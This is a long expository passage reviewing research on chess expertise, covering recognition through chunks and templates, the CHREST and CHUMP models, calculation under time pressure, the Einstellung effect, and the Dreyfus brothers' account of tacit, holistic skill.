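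This is good evidence that chunks are tied to particular squares, but much weaker evidence about colour. Flipping a board top to bottom puts White's formations where Black's usually stand, and the players remembered these boards about as well as normal ones. The program also lost only about two points, even though it stored White's and Black's patterns separately, so the experiment could hardly have shown whether people store them separately too. Gobet and Simon rejected Holding's whole reduction, but their data don't settle whether the number of chunks should be halved for colour.

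The estimate is also imprecise because each doubling of the number of chunks raised the program's recall by about the same amount. A small error in a master's recall score therefore produces a large error in the estimated number of chunks. The figure of 50,000 is best taken as an order of magnitude, and a later simulation of a master used 100,000.

### What chunks left unexplained

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart pointed out that a position contains several chunks, which will suggest several moves, and that Simon had not explained how a player chooses among them. Gobet and Chassy accept this and add that even a single chunk may suggest several moves. The brothers also objected that chunks are defined without regard to the rest of the board, whereas they believed an expert grasps the position as a whole. Holding similarly complained that groups of two to four pieces seem too small to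 carry much meaning or to suggest a plan.

Holding also argued that experts store information in long-term memory faster than the theory allowed. In the original account, a player who has just seen a position keeps only a few labels in short-term memory, each pointing to a chunk, so doing another task before recalling the position should push the labels out. But Gobet and Simon acknowledge in *Five Seconds or Sixty?* (2000) that such interruptions have relatively little effect on masters, who can also recall several boards seen one after another. Masters must be putting something into long-term memory during the few seconds they see a board, although learning a new chunk is supposed to take eight to ten seconds.

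De Groot thought that recognition was not enough. He argued that intuition both recalls old solutions and combines familiar elements into new ones.

### Templates

Gobet and Simon answered most of these objections by keeping the idea of chunks and proposing that some grow into templates. This can happen to a frequently used chunk when a player meets many versions of the same kind of position. A template has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces and slots for details that vary, such as which piece stands on a certain square or where a certain pawn is.

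A master who sees a position from a familiar opening first recognises a few chunks, which bring a template to mind. The template supplies the usual arrangement of pieces, and the master then corrects it and fills in its slots. Filling a slot takes about a quarter of a second, while creating a new chunk takes eight seconds. Because the template is already in long-term memory, the details in its slots are stored there too, which would explain why an interruption does not wipe them out. A template can also cover much of the board, giving the player a sense of the whole position. Learning one may take hours, and Gobet and Simon expected masters to have several thousand and amateurs to have few.

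The mirror-image study gives some support for units of this size. In normal positions, the masters' largest chunk averaged 11.2 pieces, and they recalled about four chunks per position. Chase and Simon's master produced more chunks, but his first one, usually the largest, averaged only 3.8 pieces in the middlegame.

The Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma built boards by joining quarters of four different games, with each quarter in its original place. Players remembered them about as well as real positions, although no single template should match such a mixture, so local chunks are apparently sometimes enough for good recall. David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang, however, argue that familiar patterns do not explain all of the experts' advantage. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* reports that they think strategic knowledge also helps, even when two positions share strategic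 ideas but no visible pattern.

### How CHREST looks at a board

Gobet and his colleagues turned much of the theory into a program called CHREST, for "Chunk Hierarchy and REtrieval STructures". It learns patterns by scanning positions from master games, whereas its predecessor relied on chunks that its programmers chose in advance.

CHREST has a simulated eye that sees the squares within two steps of the one it is looking at, at most 25. The program runs the pieces on those squares through a branching series of tests, such as whether there is a white pawn on f2. Gobet and Chassy call this a discrimination network, which is different from a neural network. Each answer leads to another test until the program reaches the stored chunk that fits best. It then places a pointer to that chunk in a short-term memory that holds three pointers. When a fourth arrives, the program drops the oldest, but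 it always keeps the pointer to the largest chunk.

The largest chunk also helps decide where the simulated eye goes next. If one of the branches below it tests for a white pawn on f2, the program looks at f2. If the pawn is there, the program has found a larger chunk. When no branch is available, the program uses simpler rules, such as looking at a part of the board it has not yet visited. In simulations of masters, the eye rests on each point for an average of 272 milliseconds, close to the 260 measured in human masters.

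The program learns through the same network. If the chunk it reaches is correct but incomplete, the program adds the missing detail, which takes two seconds of simulated time. If the chunk conflicts with the board, the program adds a new branch and a new chunk, which takes eight seconds. A chunk of at least five elements becomes a template when at least three of the chunks below it share a piece, a square or a smaller chunk, and the shared item then becomes a slot.

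Gobet and Chassy describe a run in which CHREST looked at a position with 24 pieces for five simulated seconds. After 240 milliseconds it had recognised a template for Black's castled king, though the match was approximate and three of the template's eight pieces were on the wrong squares. By 1.6 seconds it had filled slots with several other pieces, including the black queen and two knights in the centre. At about three seconds it recognised a second template, for White's castled king. By the end it could place 21 pieces correctly, about as many as a strong master, and would have misplaced three.

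The program had still not connected the black queen with the white king, which was in danger of immediate checkmate. Only one of four human masters who looked at the same position for five seconds noticed the threat. A player can take in nearly all the pieces and still miss the most important fact about them, so doing well on a recall test does not show that the player has understood the position.

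CHREST can also be used to study how people begin to acquire chunks. *In Search of Templates* (Gobet and Jackson, 2001) describes two people who knew almost nothing about chess and practised memorising positions over 15 sessions. Their recall and the size of their chunks grew quickly at first and then more slowly, as template theory predicts.

### Choosing among the suggested moves

CHREST stores positions but does not choose moves. Gobet and Peter Jansen built a variant called CHUMP that does. It learns patterns of pieces in one network and moves in another, and links them by studying master games. When the patterns in a position are linked to different moves, CHUMP weighs how many patterns support each move and how often that move appeared with each pattern during training.

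CHUMP's voting answers the Dreyfus brothers' question of how a recognition system could settle on one move, though it is not evidence that people choose moves this way. CHUMP played weakly, which Gobet and Chassy attribute to its inability to look ahead. They also note that it learned only a small part of what a master knows. It did better in positions that required general judgement than in those that required exact tactics, as expected of a player that relies on recognition alone.

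The theory goes well beyond what the programs do. Gobet and Chassy assume that masters' chunks and templates also lead to plans, tactical tricks and rules of thumb, and that the conditions can be ideas as well as arrangements of pieces. This would help answer de Groot's objection, because a familiar plan can lead to a new move in a new position. In *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997), Gobet adds that templates may help a player look ahead, partly by making up for details that fade from the imagined board.

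Gobet and Chassy also added emotion to the theory, proposing that a chunk becomes associated with a feeling when the two occur together often enough. A pattern that has regularly come before an attack on the player's own king might then cause slight unease, which draws attention to the danger before the player has worked out what it is. This fits how players talk about positions that "feel wrong". But neither program includes the idea, and its support comes from general research on emotion and the brain, not from experiments on chess players.

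On any version of the theory, recognition should be least reliable where a player has little practice. The endgame of king and queen against king and rook, for example, rarely comes up, though textbooks treat it as elementary and cover it in a few pages. Gobet (1997), in *Can Deep Blue make us happy?*, reports Jansen's finding that even world-class grandmasters took on average four times as many moves as necessary to win it against perfect defence. In many cases this would have cost them the win, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

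### First impressions under test

The theory is meant to explain good moves and judgements as well as the memory that recall experiments measure. Klein, Wolf and colleagues tested part of this in 1995 by looking at the first move players thought of. According to Gobet and Chassy, that move was usually good enough to play, so players did not have to list and compare options to find a reasonable one.

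Campitelli and Gobet (2004) gave players chess problems with very little time to think. A grandmaster solved nearly half of them within 10 seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5 percent. However, each figure describes at most a single level of play, and 10 seconds is enough for a grandmaster to calculate a little. A later paper that Gobet co-authored gives the viewing time as five seconds.

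Küchelmann and colleagues used much simpler positions, with three pieces on a four-by-four board, and asked players whether the king was in checkmate or merely in check. When a similar position had flashed up just before a checkmate, experts recognised the mate in about 0.8 seconds, intermediate players in 1.25 and novices in 1.76. The experts were also more accurate. The researchers attribute the experts' advantage to stored chunks of typical checks and mates. These times leave little room for deliberate calculation, so the result supports the idea that players can grasp what a pattern means as they recognise it.

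The largest test of first impressions used judgements instead of moves. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, recruited 63 players, from candidate masters to members of the world elite. Eight had ratings above 2700, at a time when only 39 people in the world did. Each saw 56 positions for five seconds apiece and then rated them on a seven-step scale, from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. The researchers measured the error as the number of steps between the player's answer and the verdict of a strong chess program. They fitted a straight line to the results:

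evaluation error = 3.148 − 0.000721 × Elo rating

Higher-rated players made smaller errors on average and did not take longer to answer. Average error was 1.58 steps for candidate masters and 1.17 for the world-class group. Error fell by an average of about 0.29 steps for every 400 Elo points, and rating accounted for 44 percent of the variance in error between players.

These errors are larger than they may seem. The researchers chose equal numbers of positions from all seven steps, so someone who answered "equal" every time, without looking at the board, would have been off by an average of 1.71 steps. The candidate masters' average error was only slightly lower than that, and the world-class players' was about a third lower. Part of the remaining error may be unavoidable, since the program evaluated the positions by search, and some depend on tactics that nobody could be expected to see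 in five seconds. The study shows that first impressions improve with skill, even among very strong players, but not that a master's first impression is usually right.

Both Dreyfus's theory and template theory predicted that stronger players would judge better, so that result doesn't show which theory explains how the impression forms. Chassy and colleagues instead compared simple and complex positions. The average error was 1.31 steps with about 16 pieces on the board and 1.50 with about 25. They argued that a player who builds up a picture from parts needs more time when there are more parts, whereas a player who grasps the whole at once should not be affected.

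This inference is weak. The complex positions also offered about 40 legal moves on average, compared with 29 in the simple ones, so they may have been harder to judge by any method, including one that takes in everything at once. The players could also have calculated a move or two while they looked and in the two or three seconds before they answered. The advantage on scrambled boards and the gradual movement of masters' eyes are better evidence that experts build their picture from parts. But both findings come from studies of memory, and a player might remember a position in one way and judge it in another.

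### Fast recognition by explicit tests

CHREST is a symbolic program. Its chunks are lists of pieces and squares, and a programmer can read the tests in its network one by one. It recognises a familiar formation in a fraction of a second, and in the theory it represents, most of this process is tacit. Gobet and Chassy assume that people are aware of the contents of their short-term memory and of the board they imagine, but not of the steps by which they learn and recognise patterns. A player who worked this way could see that a sacrifice was promising without knowing which tests had led to it.

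The speed of a master's recognition and the master's inability to explain it therefore don't prove whether the process is symbolic or sub-symbolic. Gobet and Chassy themselves suggest that the brain stores chunks in groups of nerve cells that become active together, and artificial neural networks can also learn to judge a position without any readable list of tests.

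## How much calculation adds to recognition

A master who recognises a promising move still has to check it, and psychologists disagree about how much the checking helps. They disagree about whether players choose better moves when they have more time to calculate, and about whether better calculation explains why masters beat weaker players. These are separate questions because if three extra minutes improved everyone's moves by the same amount, calculation would help every player without explaining any of the gap between them.

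### Evidence from fast games

Most of the research relies on time limits. Recognition takes a second or two and calculation usually takes longer, so a short time limit should mainly hurt calculation. The psychologist Bruce Burns (2004) compared players' rankings in normal tournaments with their rankings in blitz, where each player has five minutes for the whole game. According to ScienceBlog's *Chess masters are quick on the trigger*, this allows about 7.5 seconds a move and forces players to rely on immediate intuition. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, report that the blitz rankings shared 64 to 81 percent of their variance with rankings by slow-game rating, which corresponds to correlations of 0.8 to 0.9. Burns concluded that differences in skill depend largely on fast processes.

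Calculation could still contribute a lot to playing strength even with a correlation this high. If everyone in a tournament played 300 Elo points worse at blitz because they could no longer calculate properly, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect.

Blitz also leaves room for calculation. The 7.5 seconds are an average, and a player who makes the obvious moves at once can save time for the hard ones. Yu-Hsuan Chang and David Lane found that blitz players, especially the stronger ones, spend considerable time on selected moves. Someone who calculates well in three minutes probably also calculates well in fifteen seconds, so the same people could be the best players at both speeds even if calculation decided many of the games.

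In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007), van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas used games from an online server and from world championship matches to test how well the difference in skill between two opponents predicts the result. The difference predicted results less well as the time limits got shorter. If strong players depended more on recognition than weak players do, they should have kept their advantage in fast games. The researchers concluded that slow processes are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. However, fast games also contain more accidents, such as losing on time in a won position, and these would make results harder to predict whatever the source of skill.

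Researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same few facts. Gobet and Simon pointed out that Garry Kasparov played only slightly worse in simultaneous matches against several masters or grandmasters than in single games, with a performance of 2646 compared with 2750. Van Harreveld and colleagues replied that a drop of that size would have moved the best player in the world to about sixtieth place. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2750 should score about 65 percent against one rated 2646. Kasparov played worse when he divided his attention, but still at grandmaster level.

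An older experiment by Calderwood and colleagues found no decline in masters' play in blitz, but its scoring was probably too crude to detect one. A chess expert judged the moves of three masters and three much weaker players, and his scores did not separate the two groups even in slow games, which the masters should have won almost every time.

### Grandmasters at two speeds

Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a chess program to compare grandmasters' errors in slow games and in rapid games, which allowed about a minute a move. The grandmasters made more errors in the rapid games, and larger ones.

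Vidulich and Tsang made a similar comparison with a wider difference in speed. In 1998 and 1999, the tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands held a blitz event alongside the main one. Twenty players took part in both, with an average rating of 2671, and eight of them were in the world's top ten. The researchers used 104 pairs of games, each a slow game and a blitz game between the same two opponents. The slow games allowed about three minutes a move. The chess program Fritz 9 compared each move, except known opening moves, with the best one it could find and calculated the loss in pawns.

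| | Slow games | Blitz games |
|---|---|---|
| Moves for which the program found a better one | 20% | 27% |
| Average loss on those moves | 0.98 pawns | 1.45 pawns |
| Average loss over all moves | 0.20 pawns | 0.38 pawns |
| Average loss over all moves, winners | 0.15 pawns | 0.29 pawns |
| Average loss over all moves, losers | 0.39 pawns | 0.57 pawns |

Eighteen of the twenty players, who were among the best in the world, played less accurately in blitz, with only a few seconds a move. Their average loss per move was 0.38 pawns, almost exactly the same as the losers' average in the slow games.

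A master's thesis, Patrick Burns's *Expert Intuition under Time Pressure* (2025; not the Burns of the 2004 study), found lower accuracy at even higher speed. It compared 200 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship with 200 from that year's Bullet Chess Championship, in which players have one minute for the whole game. The games came from different events, so differences between the players could account for part of the gap.

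Everyone in Vidulich and Tsang's sample was a grandmaster, so their comparison shows how much worse grandmasters play with less time, not what separates them from amateurs. Their claim that the results are inconsistent with fast intuition being the primary basis of expertise is therefore stronger than their data support. Chang and Lane found that stronger players make fewer blunders than weaker ones in blitz too. A grandmaster may play much worse with seven seconds than with three minutes and still play far better than an amateur given either amount of time.

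### Time in world championship games

Players also run short of time in slow games, because they choose how to spend it. Vidulich and Tsang examined eleven world championship matches involving seven players, from Mikhail Botvinnik to Kasparov. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves and then received another hour. On average they spent more than six minutes a move on moves 11 to 20, but less than two on moves 36 to 40.

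The average loss per move rose steadily between moves 21 and 40. Once the players had their extra hour, they slowed down and the loss fell sharply, so the earlier rise is unlikely to have happened simply because positions get harder as a game goes on. The drop may be somewhat exaggerated, because a player who blunders badly just before move 40 often resigns, and such games contribute little to the later figures.

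The researchers then separated moves that took less than a minute from the rest. The fast moves were better than the slow ones in most stages of the game, except in moves 36 to 40, when their quality fell sharply. Fast moves were also much better when the player had more than five minutes left on the clock. The champions could evidently tell which moves needed little thought, and they went wrong when time pressure made them play other moves just as quickly. They rarely erred on fast moves, but when they did, they lost more than a pawn on average. Their errors on slower moves were more frequent but smaller.

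A player's clock doesn't count the thinking they do during the opponent's turn. A champion may work out a reply while the opponent spends ten minutes on a move, then play it at once, and it will look like pure intuition.

Quick moves also tend to be better in professional games generally, according to the move-by-move analysis of decision times in Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter's *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*. In AlphaGalileo's *Complex decisions*, Sunde suggests that a quick decision may be a sign of strong intuition. It may also be a sign of an easy position. The world championship data suggest that hurrying doesn't help, because fast moves were good only when the player had time to think longer.

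### First thoughts and final choices

Another way to measure what calculation adds is to compare players' move choices before and after it. Moxley and colleagues (2012) asked players to think aloud while choosing moves in tactical positions, with five minutes for each. The stronger group had an average rating of 2194 and the weaker group 1836. In both groups, players' final moves were better on average than the first ones they mentioned, especially in difficult positions.

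Vidulich and Tsang report that in easy positions the stronger players stayed with their first move 73 percent of the time and the weaker players 50 percent. In difficult positions the figures were 22 and 25 percent. Even the stronger players, who were about master level, usually changed their minds in the difficult positions. The positions were tactical, and calculation helps more in those than in an ordinary middlegame. This is probably why the result looks so different from that of Klein and colleagues, who found that players' first moves were usually good enough to play.

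Some psychologists think experts do best by trusting the first option they think of, because experienced people think of few options and the best tends to come first. They call this the Take-the-First heuristic. Medvegy and colleagues (2022) found support for it with 34 chess players, including grandmasters. The first moves the players thought of were better than their second and third, and the grandmasters did as well under time pressure as without it. But each of the three skill groups had only about ten players.

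In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with 92 weaker players, whose average rating was below 2000. They used two tactical positions and two strategic ones, which called for a long-term plan. For each position, a player had 15 seconds to enter a move, 45 seconds to add other candidates and four minutes to calculate before making a final choice.

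The players kept their first move in 37.3 percent of cases. Raab and colleagues treat this as use of the heuristic of trusting the first option, but someone picking at random from two or three candidates would keep the first a third to a half of the time. First moves were not better than later ones by a statistically significant margin. The researchers suggest that the heuristic helps only at higher levels of skill.

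Raab and colleagues expected stronger players to produce fewer options, but stronger players generally produced more. Stronger players may simply think of moves faster and so be able to enter more of them in 45 seconds, but the result does not fit the picture of an expert who sees one good move and stops. Raab and colleagues also conclude that the players' intuitive choices were no worse than their considered ones, which is hard to reconcile with the study's own averages. On a scale where the best move in each position scored 5, the average was 2.32 under time pressure and 2.93 without it.

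### How far ahead players look

*Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) reports that later studies that included weaker players consistently found that stronger players searched more. De Groot had found no such difference, and for decades his finding was the main argument that recognition, rather than calculation, separates strong players from weak ones. The paper adds that Dennis Holding noticed a limit in de Groot's sample, which mostly compared grandmasters with candidate masters, who are already about 600 Elo points above the average player.

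In some studies, grandmasters searched much less than masters. Campitelli and Gobet suspected that this was because the positions had been too easy, so they tested players on very complex ones. Stronger players looked further ahead and considered many more positions, and the amount of search was sometimes ten times as high as in earlier research. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that experts rely mostly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when it is complex and they have the time.

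A player's deeper search may come from recognition, which narrows the choice of moves, rather than from a separate talent for calculation. A player who considers three moves at every turn reaches 3^5, or 243, positions after five plies. One who considers six moves reaches 6^3, or 216, positions after three plies. The more selective player therefore sees two plies further for about the same effort.

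Eye movements suggest that calculation follows soon after recognition. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes an experiment in which players looked for White's best move. Experts (average rating 2238) looked more at the relevant pieces than weaker players (average 1786) did, and the difference appeared within the first five places their eyes rested. During the first ten seconds, the experts' eyes went from short stops to longer ones, which the researchers interpreted as a change from taking in the position to solving the problem. The weaker players were still making short stops at the end of that time.

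There is also good evidence that knowledge matters when the ability to calculate stays the same. Bilalić and colleagues tested players on positions from openings they specialised in and from openings they did not play. The same players did worse outside their speciality by about one standard deviation of skill, or 200 Elo points, though a general skill at looking ahead should have worked equally well in both kinds of position. According to Chassy and Gobet, a grandmaster in an unfamiliar opening would perform only at the level of a master.

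Chassy and Gobet also estimate that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. They call this knowledge "compiled search", because other people worked out the moves over decades and a master only has to learn the results.

### Loading working memory

To interfere directly with players' thinking, Robbins and colleagues (1996), in *Working Memory in Chess*, asked them to remember positions, or choose moves in tactical ones, while doing a second task. One such task occupied inner speech, another occupied spatial memory by having players press keys in a pattern, and a third occupied general attention by having them produce letters in random order.

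Occupying inner speech had no effect, so players apparently don't need to talk themselves through a position. The key presses and the random letters impaired recall about equally, but the random letters impaired the choice of moves much more than the key presses did. Choosing a tactical move therefore takes more general attention than remembering a position, as one would expect if choosing involves calculation.

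The distractions impaired strong and weak players about equally. If strong players had chosen their moves automatically, they should have been impaired less. By contrast, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus reported on a master who played well while adding numbers. The experiments cannot completely isolate calculation, because the same distractions also disrupted memory for briefly seen positions, the task psychologists have used most to study recognition.

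### Knowing when to think

A player who can't calculate everything has to decide which positions deserve the effort. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested how well people do this with more than 12 million games from the website Lichess. For each position they estimated how much a player stood to gain by thinking:

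benefit of computation = value of the best move − value of the move that looks best at first

Stockfish searched one ply to find the move that looks best at first, and 15 plies to find the best move and score both. The scores were then converted to probabilities of winning. If the move that looks best at first gives a player a 35 percent chance of winning and the best move gives 75 percent, the benefit is the difference, 0.4. If the deeper search confirms the first choice, the benefit is zero.

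In one example, the one-ply search selects a queen move that captures a pawn. But the queen protects the king, and once it leaves, White can sacrifice a rook and force checkmate. A player who stops to think saves the game by finding the right move, which is to offer an exchange of queens.

Players thought longer when the benefit of calculation was larger. In games of ten minutes a side, they spent about 6.7 seconds more when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero, and in one-minute games about 0.67 seconds more. The relationship was modestly stronger in higher-rated players at every time limit. It also held when a model trained to imitate weaker players replaced the one-ply search, so it does not depend on using Stockfish to estimate a player's first impression.

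A player cannot know in advance what calculation will reveal, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the benefit a player might expect from it. This expected benefit is high when several moves look similar in value and calculation could change their ranking. It predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Players thought longer in such positions even when their first choice turned out to be right.

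Thinking also uses up clock time, and a player who runs out of time loses. The researchers measured how much players' winning chances fell in real games as their clocks ran down. This loss rose faster than the time spent thinking, and it was larger for a player with little time left. A player who balanced the loss against the benefit of thinking would think longer in critical positions, but each further increase in the benefit would add less time. The players' thinking times followed this pattern, although they did not adjust to their remaining time as closely as would have been optimal by this calculation.

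The data fit two explanations. Strong players may recognise a critical position at a glance and then decide to calculate, or they may start checking the first move they think of in every position, stopping quickly when it works and continuing when it fails. Russek and colleagues leave open which process players use. Either way, part of a strong player's skill lies in calculating more where it helps, and a comparison of total search or total time would not show this.

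### A model that tries to separate the two

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combines a model of human play with a chess engine to see what the engine adds to predictions of human moves. The model, Maia-3, is a neural network trained to predict what a person of a given rating will play. Stockfish, the engine, searches and scores the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely. A small network introduced in the paper then uses these scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities.

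Maia-3 alone predicted 60.1 percent of moves in blitz games by Lichess players rated above 3000, and MATILDA predicted 66.1 percent. Carlson interprets Maia-3 as the expert's recognition and the engine scores as a stand-in for calculation. On this reading, the six-percentage-point gain comes from moves that these players found by checking their first impressions.

The table shows Carlson's results by rating. The gain is the percentage reduction in prediction error. Prediction error is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the move actually played. Players have more time in rapid games than in blitz.

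| Lichess rating | Engine scores for blitz positions | Gain in blitz | Gain in rapid, all with engine scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700–2800 | no | 0.38% | 6.78% |
| 2800–2900 | yes | 4.15% | 11.10% |
| 2900–3000 | yes | 11.60% | 23.14% |
| above 3000 | yes | 18.47% | 32.30% |

The gain in blitz jumps at 2800, but Carlson had Stockfish score blitz positions only for players rated 2800 or more. MATILDA had no calculation to use for blitz players between 2500 and 2800, so the jump doesn't show that calculation starts to matter at 2800. In rapid games, where positions from players rated 2700 to 2800 did have scores, the gain was already 6.78 percent. Some of that gain may not come from calculation, because Maia-3 learned only from blitz games and had more room for improvement in rapid.

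The evidence is better for ratings above 2800. Carlson trained two versions of a model on the same data, one with engine scores and one without. The version without scores improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent. Adding the scores reduced the error by a further 2.3 percent between 2800 and 2900, 5.1 percent between 2900 and 3000, and 9.6 percent above 3000. The scores therefore account for most of the improvement, and they help more at higher ratings.

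It is less clear that this increase measures human calculation. Maia-3 is weakly trained at this level, because it was trained on no more games from the whole range above 2600 than from a single 100-point band lower down. As players get stronger, the engine may increasingly be making up for what the model has not learned about them. Carlson's best evidence is that the engine's scores reduced the error by 41 percent in positions where Maia-3's top prediction was a tactical mistake and the player chose the engine's top move instead. But an engine score only indicates that a move is good. The player could have found it by calculating, or could have had better intuition than Maia-3 and never considered the mistake.

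Undetected cheating could also distort the results. Carlson removed accounts that belonged to programs or had been flagged for breaking the site's rules, which made up at least three quarters of the data above 3000, but any remaining cheats would play the engine's moves regardless of their own skill. In a parallel test in the board game Go, search scores improved the prediction of professionals' moves by about 2 percent, both in games from 2014 and 2015 and in games from 2025, but did not improve it for amateurs. The effect is therefore probably not just due to professionals memorising moves from modern programs.

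### When the familiar move hides a better one

Recognition can also interfere with calculation. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was a famous five-move sequence in which White sacrifices the queen and a knight mates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other was less familiar and took only three moves. Many experts found the famous sequence but missed the shorter one, although players of similar strength could find the shorter one when a small change to the position made the famous one impossible. The familiar solution lowered the experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. The strongest players were less susceptible. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

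The experts said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the one they had already found. They may have been sincere, but the first idea still influenced where they looked, so their search never got far from it.

In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) recorded players' eye movements in problems where the best move was in a different part of the board from a familiar one. When the familiar move was good but not the best, the players who chose it kept looking at it throughout, and only some of the experts turned away from it and found the better move. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices rejected it. Checking a move therefore helps players reject a bad one much more than it helps them improve on a good one.

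The former world champion Tigran Petrosian believed that a strong master who misses a certain kind of threat at first "will not notice it" even after analysing for twenty or thirty minutes, according to The Psychologist. Petrosian once lost his queen in one move because he overlooked an attack on it. The magazine suggests that calculation can cause such accidents, because the effort of imagining future moves may push something obvious about the present position out of working memory.

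### Queen against rook

In the ending of king and queen against king and rook, recognition and calculation can both fail. Programmers have solved this ending by working backwards from finished positions and storing the result of every position in a database called a tablebase. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that tablebases are useful for studying human mistakes because they give the true outcome of a move, while a normal chess program can only estimate how good the move is.

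Players had long considered the ending a routine win for the queen before grandmasters tried to win it against a tablebase. Walter Browne bet $100 that he could, and lost. *Chess endgame statistics* dates the bet to 1978, while ChessBase's *Perfect endgame play* places it in the 1980s. At another tournament, Frederic Friedel offered $10 to anyone who could win. One player got the grandmaster Artur Jussupow to take on the computer, and that player ended up paying the $10. These are anecdotes, but they fit Gobet's account of Jansen's research, in which even world-class grandmasters took far longer than necessary to win. Jansen also studied how often people go wrong in samples of this ending.

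Even with only four pieces on the board, the win can take more than thirty moves against the best defence, which is far more than a person can calculate. The positions along the way also come up too rarely for players to learn them well. The Spectator notes that even masters who have practised the technique tend to forget it, and that the side with the queen usually wins because the defender goes wrong. When a recent online game between Ian Nepomniachtchi and Magnus Carlsen reached this ending, both players certainly knew at a glance that the queen should win, but they still had to work out which move to play.

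## Is expert skill tacit, holistic and embodied?

Template theory attributes a master's quick judgement to stored patterns that a programmer can write down as lists of pieces and squares. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, rejected this kind of explanation. They argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) and many later papers that learners start with rules but give them up by the time they become experts.

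### Five stages

In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe how an adult learns a skill from an instructor, using driving and chess as examples.

| Stage | Chess player | How the player chooses a move |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Beginner | Applies rules to simple features, such as the value of each piece |
| Advanced beginner | Beginner with some experience | Also applies maxims to things learned from examples, such as a weakened king's side |
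| Competent | Class A player | Chooses a plan and attends only to what matters for it |
| Proficient | Master | Sees at once what to aim for, then calculates how to achieve it |
| Expert | International master or grandmaster | Sees both the aim and the move |

A novice can apply rules, such as exchanging pieces whenever the gain in points exceeds the loss, without any feel for the situation. With experience the learner notices more and more, until there is too much to weigh and the learner must commit to a plan. A Class A player who decides to attack the king looks for ways to remove its defenders and ignores weaknesses elsewhere. No rule guarantees that the plan is right, so the player takes failure personally and feels mistakes "in the pit of the stomach".

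The brothers think this involvement carries some learners further. A learner who stays detached keeps revising the rules and remains merely competent. When a learner cares about the outcome, success strengthens some responses and failure inhibits others, until reactions to particular situations replace the rules. An expert has sorted situations so finely that each one calls for a single action. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, add that early teaching leaves an imprint on the brain, which would explain why experts with different experience tend to agree, though they think nobody could find the old rules there.

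There is little evidence for the stages. Gobet and Chassy note that the brothers rely mostly on anecdotes and the reader's own experience, although Patricia Benner's interviews with nurses and observations of their work give some direct support. Gobet and Chassy also object that physics experts think about problems more abstractly than novices do, whereas the brothers expected learners to move from abstract rules towards concrete cases.

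Dreyfus wrote in *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* (1996) that an expert who meets something new will at best "fall back to competence". But in the research on openings described in the previous section, grandmasters facing openings outside their repertoire fell only to about the level of a master, which is one stage down rather than two. This doesn't refute the brothers, because an unfamiliar opening still contains many familiar patterns, but the drop looks more like a gradual loss of knowledge than a return to rules.

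### A better grip

If experts do not plan, Dreyfus needs to explain why their moves so often fit together into a plan. His answer comes from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people and animals constantly tend towards a "maximal grip" on their situation. For example, visitors to a gallery move to the distance from which they can best see both a whole painting and its details, without working out what that distance is. When they are too close or too far away, they feel a slight tension and move in the direction that relieves it.

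Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, illustrates expert skill with a tennis player. A beginner tries to keep the racket perpendicular to the court. An expert in the middle of a good game feels the situation draw the arm up and the racket into position, and could not say what angle it reaches. Merleau-Ponty compared such actions to a soap bubble, which becomes a sphere because each bit of the film responds to local forces, not because the final shape guides them. Dreyfus thinks chess experts can likewise produce a long-range strategy they never had in mind by responding to one position after another, because their responses come from thousands of games in which such strategies worked.

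This account doesn't easily explain sacrifices. A player who always made the position more comfortable on the next move would never give up a bishop. Dreyfus could reply that, to someone who has seen the bishop sacrifice many times, the position feels wrong until the bishop takes the pawn. That explains familiar sacrifices well, but not how a player finds a sacrifice unlike any in earlier games. For that, a player seems to need either calculation or the recombining of known ideas that de Groot emphasised.

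### Rules that experts cannot state

The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum helped develop expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from specialists. One such program, MYCIN, diagnosed blood diseases from test results. Getting rules from the specialists was frustrating. When Feigenbaum suggested a rule that an expert seemed to be using, the expert would agree, then add that anyone who had seen enough cases would know it wasn't true. Dreyfus and Dreyfus compare this with Plato's dialogue in which Socrates asks the prophet Euthyphro for his rule for recognising piety and gets only examples.

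Feigenbaum thought experts still followed rules that they could no longer consciously access, like the steps of tying a shoe. Dreyfus and Dreyfus concluded instead that an expert "is simply not following any rules". In their view, an expert who is questioned recites rules learned at school but no longer uses them at work.

Both of these explanations predict that experts will fail to state their rules, so that failure can't decide between them. Gobet (2017), in *Three Views on Expertise*, adds the possibility that people acquire some rules without ever being conscious of them. The program CHREST is an example of how this could work, since it learns its patterns by scanning master games, without anyone stating them first.

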